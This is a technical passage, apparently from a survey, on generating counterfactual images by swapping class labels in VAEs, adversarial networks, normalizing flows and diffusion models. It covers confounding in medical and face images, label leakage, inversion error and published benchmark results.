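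Swapping only the disease label can preserve a person's age relative to the class average rather than the age itself. Suppose healthy people in the dataset have an average age of 50 and patients an average age of 70, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The generator receives only the disease label and a code that must have the same distribution in both classes. The code therefore can't contain age itself, whose distribution differs between the classes, but it can contain age relative to the class average. In that case, the swap turns a healthy 55-year-old, who is half a standard deviation above average, into a 75-year-old patient with the larger ventricles typical of that age. A viewer who compares the two scans will probably attribute the enlargement to the disease.

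This happens more reliably the better the generator meets the second condition for a label swap. The swap shows a comparable member of the other class, but not the effect of the disease. To isolate that effect, one has to give the generator age as a separate input and hold it fixed.

This only works for recorded causes. If sicker patients tend to go to one hospital and its scanner leaves a mark on the image, a generator that doesn't receive the hospital as an input will add the mark along with the disease. Pawlowski and colleagues' method assumes no hidden common causes. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues make the same assumption for the optimal transport version of their chest X-ray model. That version did better than their ordinary flow when they changed race but worse when they changed disease. They suggest that hidden causes or a poor approximation of the transport might explain this.

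Even with the right graph, a healthy scan doesn't show where a lesion would have grown. An invertible generator still has to put the lesion somewhere, so it may tie the position to some unrelated feature of the healthy brain, as $g'$ ties slant to thickness. A good model should produce several versions with the lesion in different places, just as it should produce 8s with different loops from a plain 1.

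### Age in a portrait

The question "What would this person look like at 70?" seems clear, but age, year of birth and the year of the photograph are tied together:

$$\text{year of photograph} = \text{year of birth} + \text{age}$$

Changing a person's age in a portrait means changing the year of birth, the year of the photograph, or both. A 40-year-old photographed in 2000 could become a 70-year-old photographed in 2030, or a 70-year-old born in 1930 and photographed in 2000. Wrinkles and grey hair belong in both pictures, but clothes, hairstyle and image quality may differ. A generator trained on portraits with age labels will follow whichever pattern is most common in its data.

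Ageing also affects the image indirectly. Many people need reading glasses as they get older, so a causal counterfactual should sometimes add glasses. A user who wants the face to age without gaining glasses is asking for a second intervention that holds glasses fixed.

Age has one advantage over the other hard cases, because people get older and can be photographed again. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest using a second brain scan, taken a few years later, as a counterfactual on age, though only an approximate one because illness, diet and chance also affect the brain in the meantime. In their own brain model, raising the age made the brain smaller and the ventricles slightly larger, but changing the brain's volume directly had the opposite effect on the ventricles. They stress that any such conclusion depends on the assumed graph being correct.

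### A dog turned into a car

All handwritten digits have a thickness and a slant, but a dog and a car have much less in common. Both have a position in the frame, a background and a direction of light, so a label swap can keep these. Fur length and leg position have no natural counterpart in a car. A generator can discard them, which makes it impossible to recover the original dog by swapping back, or it can pair them with car features such as paint colour. Optimal transport would pick a single pairing based on squared distance between images, which has little to do with what people mean by "the same picture with a car in it".

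One response is to split the label. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, use separate networks for an object's shape, its texture and the background. Each network receives its own label. The shape network produces a mask $m$ that is close to 1 on the object and close to 0 elsewhere, and a fixed formula combines it with the texture $f$ and the background $b$:

$$x = m \odot f + (1 - m) \odot b$$

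where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this gives $1000^3$ combinations of labels. One of their examples has the shape of a mushroom, the texture of a barrel and a grey whale's background.

With this model, "turn the dog into a car" has seven possible meanings, because the edit can change any one of the three parts, any two, or all three. Changing only the shape gives a furry car on a lawn. Whether the lawn should become a road depends on how the photographers chose their subjects. If they went to the street to take pictures of cars, the choice of subject caused the background, so the background should change. If they photographed whatever they passed on a walk, the place came before the subject, so the background should stay.

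To get the three-way split, Sauer and Geiger assume the causal structure and use a separate training penalty for each part, in addition to the class labels. For the background, they start from a network that already generates complete ImageNet pictures and penalise any visible main object until it disappears. They also train the combined image to match the original network's output. When they dropped the texture or the background penalty, the images scored higher for realism (about 195 to 198 on a standard measure, against 130 for the full model), but the parts no longer separated.

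They checked the split on coloured digits. In the training images, a digit's shape, its colour and the background colour all indicated the class, while in the test images only the shape did. A classifier trained on the original images got 10.3% of the test images right, about chance. Adding generated images that combined shapes and colours independently and were labelled by shape raised this to 89.0%. This is good evidence that the generative model had separated shape from colour in a simple case. Their evidence for a clean separation on ImageNet is mostly visual, and the texture for a small object, such as a distant bird, often includes patches of sky.

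The method needs a single main object in front of a background, and Sauer and Geiger note that medical images often lack one. It builds its counterfactuals from random noise instead of encoding a given photograph. The split also leaves some of the ambiguity unresolved. Pose depends on the shape network's noise, so nothing determines which way the car should face when the dog faces left.

### Sex and race

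De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues' model for chest X-rays includes age, sex, race and disease as variables. When a user changes the race, a separate race classifier recognises the new value about as well as it recognises race in real X-rays. The researchers warn that such classifier scores are not evidence of causal validity.

A deeper objection is that the question may not make sense. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, and separately Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart, dispute that one can change a person's social category while keeping everything else about them. A causal graph treats sex or race as one variable and its effects as others, so the effects could change while the category stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects, such as how other people treat someone, are part of what makes sex the social category that it is. If they are right, holding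 "the other features" fixed leaves nothing for the intervention to change.

A disease is different from the lesion it causes, and a doctor can describe a patient who has the disease but not yet the lesion. It is much harder to describe a person's race apart from their ancestry, their appearance, their upbringing and the way others treat them.

People who reject this objection still have to decide what should change along with race. If race affects where someone lives, what work they do and what medical care they get, and these affect the body, then a causal counterfactual should include all those effects. Holding income and medical care fixed defines a different counterfactual and may change the image. The phrase "the same patient with another race" could mean either one.

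A narrower claim avoids the objection. A label swap on recorded race can show how, according to the generator, X-rays in that dataset differ by recorded race. It can also supply altered images for testing how a classifier responds. Neither use requires a definite answer to what the patient would have looked like as a member of another race, but in both, the difference between the images may reflect age, hospital and anything else that varies with recorded race.

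## The label swap in variational autoencoders, adversarial networks and normalizing flows

Researchers first swapped labels with variational autoencoders, and later with adversarial networks and normalizing flows. Diffusion models have since overtaken all three for photographs, and Kirilenko and colleagues called them the state of the art in 2024. Autoencoders and flows are still in use. Some diffusion models work inside the compressed code of an autoencoder, and researchers are still finding basic faults in how autoencoders separate class from style (Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do, 2026, *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling*). De Sousa Ribeiro's group compared ordinary flows with its optimal transport method in 2025. Adversarial networks seem closest to falling out of use. The 2024 benchmark of counterfactual image generation still included them, but newer methods such as Factored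 Classifier-Free Guidance start from a diffusion model.

### The conditional variational autoencoder

For an image $x$ with label $y$, training adjusts the encoder $q_\phi$ and the decoder $p_\theta$ together to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{q_\phi(z \mid x, y)}\bigl[\log p_\theta(x \mid z, y)\bigr] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\bigl[q_\phi(z \mid x, y)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr]$$

This quantity is a lower bound on $\log p_\theta(x \mid y)$, the log-probability of the image given its label, which is too hard to compute directly. The first term measures reconstruction: training draws a code from the encoder's distribution, decodes it with the same label, and scores how probable the original image is under the decoder. If the decoder assumes Gaussian noise with a fixed spread on every pixel, this amounts to penalising the squared pixel error.

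The second term measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image lies from the standard normal distribution $p(z)$. For one number in the code, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals

$$\tfrac12\bigl(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\bigr)$$

If the encoder always returned a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the penalty would be zero, but the codes would contain nothing about the image. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the penalty is about 1.42 nats, or 2 bits. Every detail that the encoder puts in the code therefore adds to the penalty, while giving the label to the decoder adds nothing.

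To turn a 4 into a 9 with a trained model, one proceeds as follows:

1. Give the encoder the image and the label 4. It returns a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the code.
2. Take the means as the code, or draw a code at random from the distribution.
3. Decode this code with the label 4 and compare the result with the original.
4. Decode the same code with the label 9.
5. To learn about a classifier, run it on all three images: the original, the reconstruction and the new 9. If the reconstruction already changes the prediction, the blur may be responsible rather than the new label.

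*Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes the same procedure for facial attributes, and adds that scaling the new label can make the attribute stronger or weaker. A label halfway between "no smile" and "smile" often gives a plausible half-smile. But if the training labels were all 0 or 1, the model never decoded an intermediate value during training, so the result depends on how the network interpolates.

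### How the label leaks into the code

The objective allows the encoder to put the class into the code, even though the decoder also receives the label. Suppose the code is a single number, and the encoder gives every 4 a positive code and every 9 a negative one. If the two digits are equally common, the codes together can still follow a standard normal distribution exactly, although the sign of each code reveals the digit. During training, the decoder receives positive codes only with the label 4. When a label swap combines a positive code with the label 9, the decoder may rely on the code instead of the label and draw another 4.

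Creswell, Mohamied and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Information Factorization*, observed this problem, called label leakage, in a simple conditional autoencoder for faces. Changing the label while holding the code fixed had unpredictable effects. They reason that if the attribute doesn't change, most of the information about it must be in the code. *Latent Space Factorisation and Manipulation via Matrix Subspace Projection* (2019) describes the same problem in early conditional autoencoders, where the code often conflicted with the new attribute.

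Bach and colleagues generalise the example of the positive and negative codes. They prove that even a perfect match between the pooled codes and the standard normal distribution cannot rule out leakage. They also tested a model that encodes each MNIST digit in two parts, one for its class and one for its style. The pooled style codes were very close to the standard normal distribution, but a linear classifier identified the digit from the style code 100% of the time. When they asked the model for a particular digit and drew the style at random, it produced that digit in only 16% of cases. When they combined parts from different images, the digit in the result followed the style code 96.5% of the time.

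A more direct remedy is to match the style codes to the normal distribution separately for each class. It reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to 42.6% and raised the share of correct digits to 66%. Four different kinds of remedy left the classifier's accuracy between 21% and 46%, compared with 10% for guessing.

Another repair in the same study helps with generation but can't help with label swaps. It draws the style code from those typical of the requested class and needs no retraining. With this repair, 97% of the generated MNIST digits are correct, but only 41% of the generated images are correct on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A label swap can't use the repair because it has to keep the original image's style code.

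### A label worth 3.32 bits

Leaving the class out of the code reduces the encoder's penalty, so the objective does favour separation, but only very slightly. Ten classes carry at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits of information. A CIFAR-10 image consists of $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3072$ numbers, which take 9,216 bits to encode at 3 bits per number. The label's information is at most 0.036% of that. A model that ignored the label could compensate by encoding each number with about 0.001 fewer bits.

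Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, examined the effects of this imbalance in practice. They trained conditional normalizing flows, which can compute the probability of an image under each label, and used them as classifiers by picking the label that made the image most probable. With the ordinary objective, the flow classified 96.9% of MNIST digits correctly but only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images. Adding a classification term to the objective raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 83.2%, but encoding an image then took 3.54 bits per number in the image instead of 3.47. This adds around 200 bits per image, far more than the information the label carries.

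Even under the models that classified well, a wrong label made an image barely anomalous. For a ten-class model to assign the right class a probability of 99.999%, the image only has to be about 20 bits more probable under that class than under each of the others, and the probabilities of ordinary images differ by much more than this. Fetaya and colleagues plotted the probabilities of test images under the correct label and under the most likely wrong one, and found the gap much smaller than the variation between images.

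This is a problem for Artelt and Hammer's definition of a plausible counterfactual, which requires the new image to be reasonably probable under the target class. With such a model, an unaltered photograph of a cat can be about as probable under the label "dog" as many real photographs of dogs. The definition then effectively requires only that the classifier return "dog", and an adversarial example can meet that requirement.

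The researchers then blended pairs of images from different classes pixel by pixel. A good model should assign a low probability to a half-and-half blend. On MNIST, every blend passed as a real image in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, every blend passed in all 1,179 pairs, although the same threshold rejected about a fifth of the real test images.

They attribute the difference to how much of an image the class determines. If a digit is known to be a 7, most of its pixels are easy to predict, but knowing that a photograph shows a cat leaves its pose, position and background open. To test this, they replaced the black background of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but it accepted blends as it had on CIFAR-10. A label swap that works well on plain MNIST may therefore fail on the same digits when the background is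 complicated.

### An adversary that reads the code

Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017), in *Fader Networks*, report that without an additional constraint their decoder learned to ignore the attributes, so changing them had no effect. Their remedy is a second network, the discriminator, which tries to predict the attribute from the code alone. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and changing the encoder so that the discriminator fails. For an attribute $y$ that is 0 or 1, the encoder $E$ and decoder $g$ minimise

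$$\lVert g(E(x), y) - x \rVert^2 \;-\; \lambda \log P_{\text{dis}}\bigl(1 - y \mid E(x)\bigr)$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second is small when the discriminator gives a high probability to the wrong attribute. If the code no longer contains the attribute, the decoder has to use the label to reconstruct the face.

If $\lambda$ is too large, the encoder removes other information along with the attribute and the images become blurry, but if it is too small, the label has little effect. Lample and colleagues started with $\lambda = 0$ and raised it to only 0.0001 over the first 500,000 training steps, because without this gradual start the discriminator had too much influence on the encoder.

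Online workers rated faces from CelebA. Some judged whether an image was a real photograph, and others whether it showed the attribute.

| Attribute | Reconstruction judged real | Swapped image judged real | Swapped image shows the new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth open or closed | 88.4% | 79.0% | 66.2% |
| Smile | 75.2% | 31.4% | 97.1% |
| Glasses | 78.8% | 45.3% | 76.6% |

For comparison, the workers accepted real photographs about 90% of the time. The smile changed most reliably but looked the least natural. An earlier adversarial network did much worse, and workers saw the new value in only 9.9% of the images where it had swapped the smile. Lample and colleagues didn't measure whether the swapped faces still looked like the same person, because the reconstructions were good and they had no reason to suspect a problem.

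Creswell and colleagues added a similar adversary to a variational autoencoder and report that the model could edit smiles in more than 90% of test cases. Their encoder also predicts the attribute, so the model contains its own classifier.

Adversarial training can still leave class information in the encoder's codes. It removes only what the discriminator can detect, and a larger network or one trained for longer might detect more. Poor discriminator accuracy does not prove that the information is gone. If the discriminator is confidently wrong about every image, reversing its answers recovers the attribute perfectly. Training the discriminator further should correct this, but the two networks may keep adjusting to each other without converging. A better check is to freeze the encoder after training and fit a new classifier to its codes.

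Removing the attribute completely causes a different problem. *Latent Space Factorisation and Manipulation via Matrix Subspace Projection* warns that the decoder may associate "glasses" with an older or more masculine face. If older people in the dataset wear glasses more often, a perfect adversary would produce this effect, because the code could keep only a person's age relative to the group average. The patient in the brain-scan example aged for the same reason.

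### Checks on the output

Instead of inspecting the code, one can check the finished image. Cycle consistency requires that swapping the label and then swapping it back should recover the original. If $S_{y \to y'}$ stands for the whole swap, the penalty is

$$\bigl\lVert x - S_{y' \to y}\bigl(S_{y \to y'}(x)\bigr) \bigr\rVert_1$$

This discourages the generator from replacing the person or the background, because it could not then restore them. It does not penalize a generator that ignores the label, since returning the input unchanged both times gives a perfect score. The generator from the handwriting example that turned thick, upright As into slanted Bs also passes, because the return swap undoes the rotation.

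The penalty can also encourage hidden traces of the original image. When a generator removes a pair of glasses, it has to be able to restore the same frames. Many different frames could have sat on the same bare face, so the generator can succeed only if the edited image records which ones were there. Faint pixel patterns that a viewer wouldn't see would be enough. If a classifier responds to those patterns, the change in its prediction is not due to the missing glasses alone.

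De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tried a more direct check in 2023. After ordinary training, they generated counterfactuals with random new labels and adjusted the model until a separate predictor $q_\psi$ could read the new label from the image:

$$\max \; \mathbb E\bigl[\log q_\psi(y' \mid x')\bigr] \quad \text{subject to reconstruction and code penalty getting no worse overall}$$

In their chest X-rays, this step raised the predictor's score for recognising a changed disease from about 0.72 to 0.982, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a changed race, the score rose from about 0.58 to 0.867. The low starting scores are good evidence that the original model often ignored the new label. The higher scores are weaker evidence that the step fixed this, because the researchers used the same kind of predictor to train the model and to judge its images. The model could raise its score by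 adding texture that this predictor responds to but a doctor would never notice.

### Blur and hierarchical autoencoders

Autoencoders tend to produce blurry images because the code does not specify every detail. If the same code fits a hair slightly to the left and a hair slightly to the right, the decoder can minimise its expected squared error by drawing a faint smear across both positions. A larger code could specify the hair's position, but the penalty discourages this.

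A hierarchical autoencoder divides the code into layers $z_L, \dots, z_1$. The first layer, $z_L$, sets the coarse structure of the image, and each later one adds detail that depends on the layers before it:

$$p(z_{1:L}) = p(z_L)\prod_{i=1}^{L-1} p(z_i \mid z_{i+1}, \dots, z_L)$$

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues adapted this design to counterfactuals by feeding the labels into every layer of the decoder while keeping the distribution of the codes independent of the labels. On the same MNIST variant, a digit classifier recognised the new digit in 99.49% of swapped images. Pawlowski and colleagues' model had come close to this accuracy only with a heavier penalty on the code, which raised the average error in stroke brightness after a digit change from 10.4 to 15.1 on a scale of 0 to 255. The hierarchical model's error was 1.87.

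They also produced brain scans and chest X-rays of 192 by 192 pixels, which they describe as sharp from visual inspection. The extra layers did not solve leakage, since the model often ignored the labels of these same X-rays before the additional training.

In a second version, the expected code depends on the label, so the swap must update the code too. It measures how far each number in the original code lies from the encoder's expected value, then applies the same deviation to an expected value recalculated with the new label. This is the same calculation that kept a digit "somewhat bright for its thickness". The two versions performed about equally well, although updating the code made the result more likely to drift from the original.

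### Adversarial generators that take the image as input

A standard adversarial network turns random noise into images and has no encoder, so it can't perform a label swap on a given photograph. One solution is to train an encoder afterwards, an approach used for the older network in Lample and colleagues' comparison. Its reconstructions were poor, and workers judged at most 23% of them real even when no attribute was changed.

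Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, give the image to the generator directly:

$$x' = G\bigl(x, \, y_M, \, y_T, \, z\bigr)$$

Here $y_M$ is the classifier's prediction for the original image $x$, $y_T$ is the target prediction, and $z$ is optional random noise. Both labels refer to the classifier's predictions, and the method never needs the dataset label. The other features have no separate code, so the generator must infer from the image what to keep. Once trained, it produces a counterfactual in a single pass.

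The training loss for images is the sum of four penalties. The discriminator in the last row is a second network that learns to tell real images from generated ones, given the class each image is supposed to have.

| Penalty | Weight for CelebA | Low when | Also low for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction: difference between the classifier's output for $x'$ and $y_T$ | 0.5 | The classifier returns the target | An adversarial example |
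| Distance: $\lVert x - x' \rVert_1$ | 2 | Few pixels change much | An exact copy of $x$ |
| Cycle: distance between $x$ and the result of swapping back | 2 | The original is recoverable | An exact copy of $x$ |
| Realism: the discriminator's verdict on $x'$ and $y_T$ | 1 | The image looks like a real member of the target class | A realistic picture of someone else |

Minimizing any one penalty alone gives a useless solution, so the method combines them. The weights on the penalties determine how much an image may differ from the original in order to look realistic.

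For CelebA, the researchers divided faces into four classes by whether the person was young and whether they were smiling. Their classifier was right 81.8% of the time. They compared their generator with Born Identity Network, an earlier method that does use dataset labels, by scoring 50,000 counterfactuals from each. Their method had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 5.76, and the earlier one had 96.56. FID compares the statistics of real and generated images inside a pretrained network, and lower is better. Their method also did better on two other measures of image quality. The earlier method tended to give every face much the same smile.

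This is strong evidence that the images are realistic, but not that they work as explanations. FID compares whole collections of images, so a generator that returned every photograph unchanged would score close to zero. Van Looveren and colleagues do not report how often these CelebA faces changed the classifier's prediction.

Their heartbeat experiment is more informative. It used 5,000 heartbeats from one patient with severe heart failure, which a classifier sorted into normal and abnormal with 99% accuracy. The baseline, CFProto, searches for a small change, guided by a typical example of each class. It made smaller changes than the generator (0.45 against 0.57), and its counterfactuals taken together were slightly closer to the real heartbeats. But the generator's counterfactuals were closer to real heartbeats of the class the classifier now assigned them to. Their distances were 0.096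 for normal heartbeats and 0.15 for abnormal ones, against 0.22 and 0.21 for CFProto.

CFProto's altered heartbeats mostly stayed among those of their original class, and the researchers compare many of its changes to adversarial perturbations. Such a heartbeat can be realistic without showing what the target class looks like, just like an ordinary 3 that a classifier labels a 7.

The third experiment, on census records, shows the opposite risk. The generator's counterfactuals again came closest to the real distribution of each class, ahead of those from CFProto and DiCE, another search method. To change one person's predicted income from below to above $50,000, the generator turned an unmarried 20-year-old with a high-school education into a married 54-year-old with a bachelor's degree, a large capital gain and a 63-hour work week. The new profile is believable for a high earner, but it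 gives the original person little idea which of these differences mattered.

The framework doesn't require an adversarial network. A variant for heartbeats uses an autoencoder to produce the change and replaces the discriminator with a penalty on the distance to real heartbeats in the target class. Kirilenko and colleagues describe other adversarial designs that restrict the edit, for example by generating a mask of the region to change and copying everything else from the original.

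### Exact inversion in normalizing flows

A normalizing flow turns an image into a code through a series of steps, each of which one can undo exactly. Fetaya and colleagues describe the usual step, called a coupling layer. It splits its input into two halves, $a$ and $b$, leaves the first half alone and uses it to scale and shift the second:

$$(a, b) \;\longmapsto\; \bigl(a, \; s(a) \odot b + t(a)\bigr)$$

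If $a = 2$, $b = 5$, $s(2) = 3$ and $t(2) = 1$, the result is $(2, 16)$. To reverse the step, we read off $a = 2$, compute $s$ and $t$ again, and get $b = (16 - 1)/3 = 5$. The functions $s$ and $t$ can be complicated neural networks because we never have to invert them, but the scale $s(a)$ must not be zero. Later layers split the numbers differently so that all of them change.

The steps also give the exact probability of an image. If $z$ is the final code and $J_i$ describes how step $i$ stretches the space around its input, then

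$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p(z \mid y) + \sum_i \log \lvert \det J_i \rvert$$

For a coupling layer, the stretching term is just the sum of the logarithms of the scales.

There are two common ways to add the label. One is to give it to $s$ and $t$ in every layer, so the same code produces different images under different labels. The other, which Fetaya and colleagues used, keeps the steps the same for every label but gives each class its own Gaussian distribution of codes. To swap the label with this second method, we run the flow forwards, move each number in the code to the same relative position in the target class's Gaussian (as when 3 became 12 in the worked example), and run the flow backwards.

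Decoding under the original label therefore returns the original image, with no separately trained encoder and no reconstruction blur. This doesn't guarantee that decoding under a new label gives a correct image. In the worked example, the generator that used the image itself as its code is invertible but ignores the label. Fetaya and colleagues' model with 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also exactly invertible.

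Invertibility also prevents compression. The code must contain as many numbers as the image, which is 36,864 for a 192 by 192 greyscale scan. Each layer can make only a restricted kind of change, so a flow needs many layers to make a complicated one. For CIFAR-10, Fetaya and colleagues used 64 blocks of layers and doubled the number of channels by adding random noise, because extra channels partly offset the restriction. Flow matching, a newer way of training such models, avoids these restricted layers.

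A flow can't discard any information either, so when it turns a dog into a car, the length of the dog's fur has to affect the car somehow.

In practice, a variational autoencoder can behave much like a flow. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues point out that Pawlowski and colleagues assumed almost no pixel noise in their autoencoder, and that under this condition a trained encoder nearly inverts its decoder. They give this flow-like behavior as part of the reason the model reconstructed images much better than it generated new ones.

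## The label swap in diffusion and flow-matching models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. In training, one takes an image $x_0$, mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

and trains a network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y)$ to predict the noise from the mixture, the step number $t$ and the label $y$. The number $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 at $t=0$ to almost 0 at the last step $T$, where only noise remains. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. In the original procedure each step also adds some fresh noise, so the same start can lead to different images. *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport* (2022) points out that a model sampled in this way has no single latent space. A label swap needs one, because it has to keep the code fixed.

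### Deterministic sampling and its inversion

*Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) introduced a sampling rule, DDIM, that leaves out the fresh noise and works with a network that is already trained. Each step estimates the clean image and then mixes this estimate with the same predicted noise at the next lower level:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)$$

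The final image now depends only on the label and the starting noise $x_T$, so $x_T$ can serve as the latent code. To find the code of a given photograph, one solves the same equations for $x_t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\tfrac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}}\;x_{t-1} + \Bigl(\sqrt{1-\alpha_t} - \sqrt{\tfrac{\alpha_t(1-\alpha_{t-1})}{\alpha_{t-1}}}\Bigr)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)$$

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cycle Diffusion Model for Counterfactual Image Generation*, describe inversion as a popular way to make counterfactuals with diffusion models. The label swap goes as follows:

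1. Start from the image and apply the inversion step repeatedly with the source label. This adds noise, but it is the noise that the network predicts, not random noise.
2. Keep the resulting noise as the latent code.
3. Apply the sampling step repeatedly with the target label until the noise is gone.

In the worked example with normal distributions, a perfect network and very small steps would turn the input 3 into the code 1 and then into 12, exactly as before. The paths of different inputs can't cross on a line, so every number keeps its rank within its class.

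### Why the original image doesn't quite come back

The inversion equation has $x_t$ on both sides, because computing $x_t$ requires the noise that the network would predict at $x_t$. The usual solution is to feed the network the previous point $x_{t-1}$ instead and assume the prediction is nearly the same.

A single step for class A (mean 2, standard deviation 1) shows the effect. At $\alpha = 0.64$, the best possible noise prediction is $0.6\,(x - 1.6)$. For the input 3 this gives 0.84, so the inversion step returns $0.8 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 0.84 = 2.904$. On the way back the network receives 2.904, predicts 0.7824, and the sampling step returns 3.043 instead of 3. With a smaller step, to $\alpha = 0.9216$, the result is 3.003. The error in a single step like this one is

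$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}{\sqrt{\alpha}}\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_0) - \epsilon_\theta(x_1)\bigr]$$

so it depends on how much the prediction changes between neighbouring points. *Tuning-Free Inversion-Enhanced Control for Consistent Image Editing* (2023) traces the reconstruction error of real image models to the same difference. The errors accumulate over the steps. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* reports that more steps reduced the reconstruction error on CIFAR-10, and *Task-Oriented Diffusion Inversion for High-Fidelity Text-based Editing* (2024) notes that the approximation is especially poor in newer models that generate an image in only a few steps.

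Guidance makes the problem worse. Conditional diffusion models often follow their label only weakly, so most users strengthen it by comparing the prediction under the label with the prediction under an empty label $\varnothing$:

$$\epsilon_g = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y) + w\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

With $w=0$, this is the ordinary prediction. A larger $w$ exaggerates whatever distinguishes images with the label from images in general, and it multiplies any inversion error in the bracket by the same factor. *CFG++* (2024) shows that this error can be significant even when the unlabelled prediction hardly changes between steps, so a stable inversion requires lower guidance, which weakens the edit.

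One can also invert without guidance and apply it only during generation, but the generation path then departs from the inversion path even if the label stays the same. Null-text inversion, described in *Improving Tuning-Free Real Image Editing with Proximal Guidance* (2023), corrects this by optimising the empty label for every image, separately at each step, until the guided path follows the inversion path. *SimInversion* (2024) instead looks for a better guidance strength on the source side, and finds that a weaker setting than the ordinary labelled prediction can work best, for example halfway between the unlabelled and labelled predictions.

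### Exact inversion with two copies

*EDICT* (2022) removes the approximation by borrowing the idea of the coupling layer from normalizing flows. It processes two copies of the image, $x$ and $y$, and uses each to predict the noise in the other. *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023) writes the denoising step as

$$\begin{aligned} x' &= a\,x_t + b\,\epsilon_\theta(y_t), & x_{t-1} &= p\,x' + (1-p)\,y', \\ y' &= a\,y_t + b\,\epsilon_\theta(x'), & y_{t-1} &= p\,y' + (1-p)\,x_{t-1} \end{aligned}$$

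where $a$ and $b$ are the coefficients of the DDIM step. To go backwards, one first undoes the mixing on the right, which gives $y'$ and then $x'$. Since $x'$ is now known, one can compute $\epsilon_\theta(x')$ and recover $y_t$, and with $y_t$ one can compute $\epsilon_\theta(y_t)$ and recover $x_t$. The network always receives exactly the same input in both directions, so the original image returns up to rounding error. The mixing is there because the two copies otherwise drift apart and produce distorted images.

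*Exact Diffusion Inversion via Bi-directional Integration Approximation* (2023) points out that EDICT evaluates the network twice as often as DDIM. *Rex* (2025) makes the more basic objection that EDICT's total error need not shrink as the steps get smaller, because the error of each step shrinks only in proportion to the step size while more steps are needed. DDIM approximates a continuous path from noise to image, and its total error does shrink with the step size. EDICT's two copies can return exactly to where they started after following a path that the trained model doesn't really define. As with normalizing flows, exact inversion doesn't guarantee a correct image under the new label.

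### Text tokens learned from a classifier's predictions

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, built an early label swap for classifiers on top of EDICT. Their method, TIME, uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model that generates images from text. It leaves the model's weights alone and learns only some new "words", which are lists of numbers that take the place of a word in the prompt:

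1. Learn a context token from all the training images, without labels. It captures what the images have in common, for example that they are portraits.
2. Run the classifier on the images. For each class, learn a class token from the images that the classifier assigns to it.
3. To explain a decision, invert the image with a prompt that contains the context token and the token of the predicted class.
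4. Denoise with the token of the target class in its place, and check whether the classifier now returns the target.

TIME needs only the classifier's predictions, so it also works without access to the classifier's weights or gradients. It uses these predictions as labels instead of the dataset labels.

Jeanneret and colleagues found that exact inversion recovered the images but left many of them hard to change. They therefore replaced the empty label in the guidance formula with the source prompt, so each step pushes towards the target class and away from the source class. They also stopped the inversion partway. After 25 of the 50 steps, much of the original image is still visible in the noise, and after 35, less of it is.

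The experiments used 1,000 portraits from CelebA-HQ, a higher-quality version of CelebA, and a smile classifier to test combinations of steps and guidance. Face similarity measures how alike the faces are before and after the label swap.

| Inversion steps | Guidance $w$ | Predictions flipped | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 30.1% | 0.896 |
| 25 | 5 | 50.1% | 0.823 |
| 30 | 3 | 62.1% | 0.815 |
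| 30 | 5 | 80.8% | 0.730 |
| 35 | 3 | 87.1% | 0.723 |
| 35 | 5 | 95.0% | 0.631 |

The more often the prediction flips, the less the new face looks like the original. Jeanneret and colleagues advise raising the guidance before the number of steps when the prediction doesn't flip. In their own results, though, raising the number of steps first seems better for preserving face similarity. Going from 25 steps with guidance 5 to 30 steps with guidance 3 increases the share of images that flip by 12 percentage points, with almost no loss of similarity.

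In the same comparison, pushing away from the source class mostly achieved the same trade-off between flip rate and similarity as ordinary guidance, but in fewer steps, which saves time. At 35 steps and guidance 4, adding the push raised the flip rate from 75.9% to 92.9% but lowered similarity from 0.775 to 0.673. At 30 steps and the same guidance strength, the full method had a flip rate of 74.0% and a similarity of 0.771, almost the same as ordinary guidance at 35 steps.

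In the main experiment, TIME tried up to four increasingly strong settings per image and kept the first that flipped the classifier's prediction. It flipped 97.1% of the smile predictions, and 96.6% of the new images passed a face-verification test as the same person. For a classifier of young and old faces, it flipped 89.9% of the predictions, and only 79.3% of the new images passed the test. On the same task, at least 95% of the images from DiME and from ACE, two diffusion methods that use the classifier's gradients, passed.

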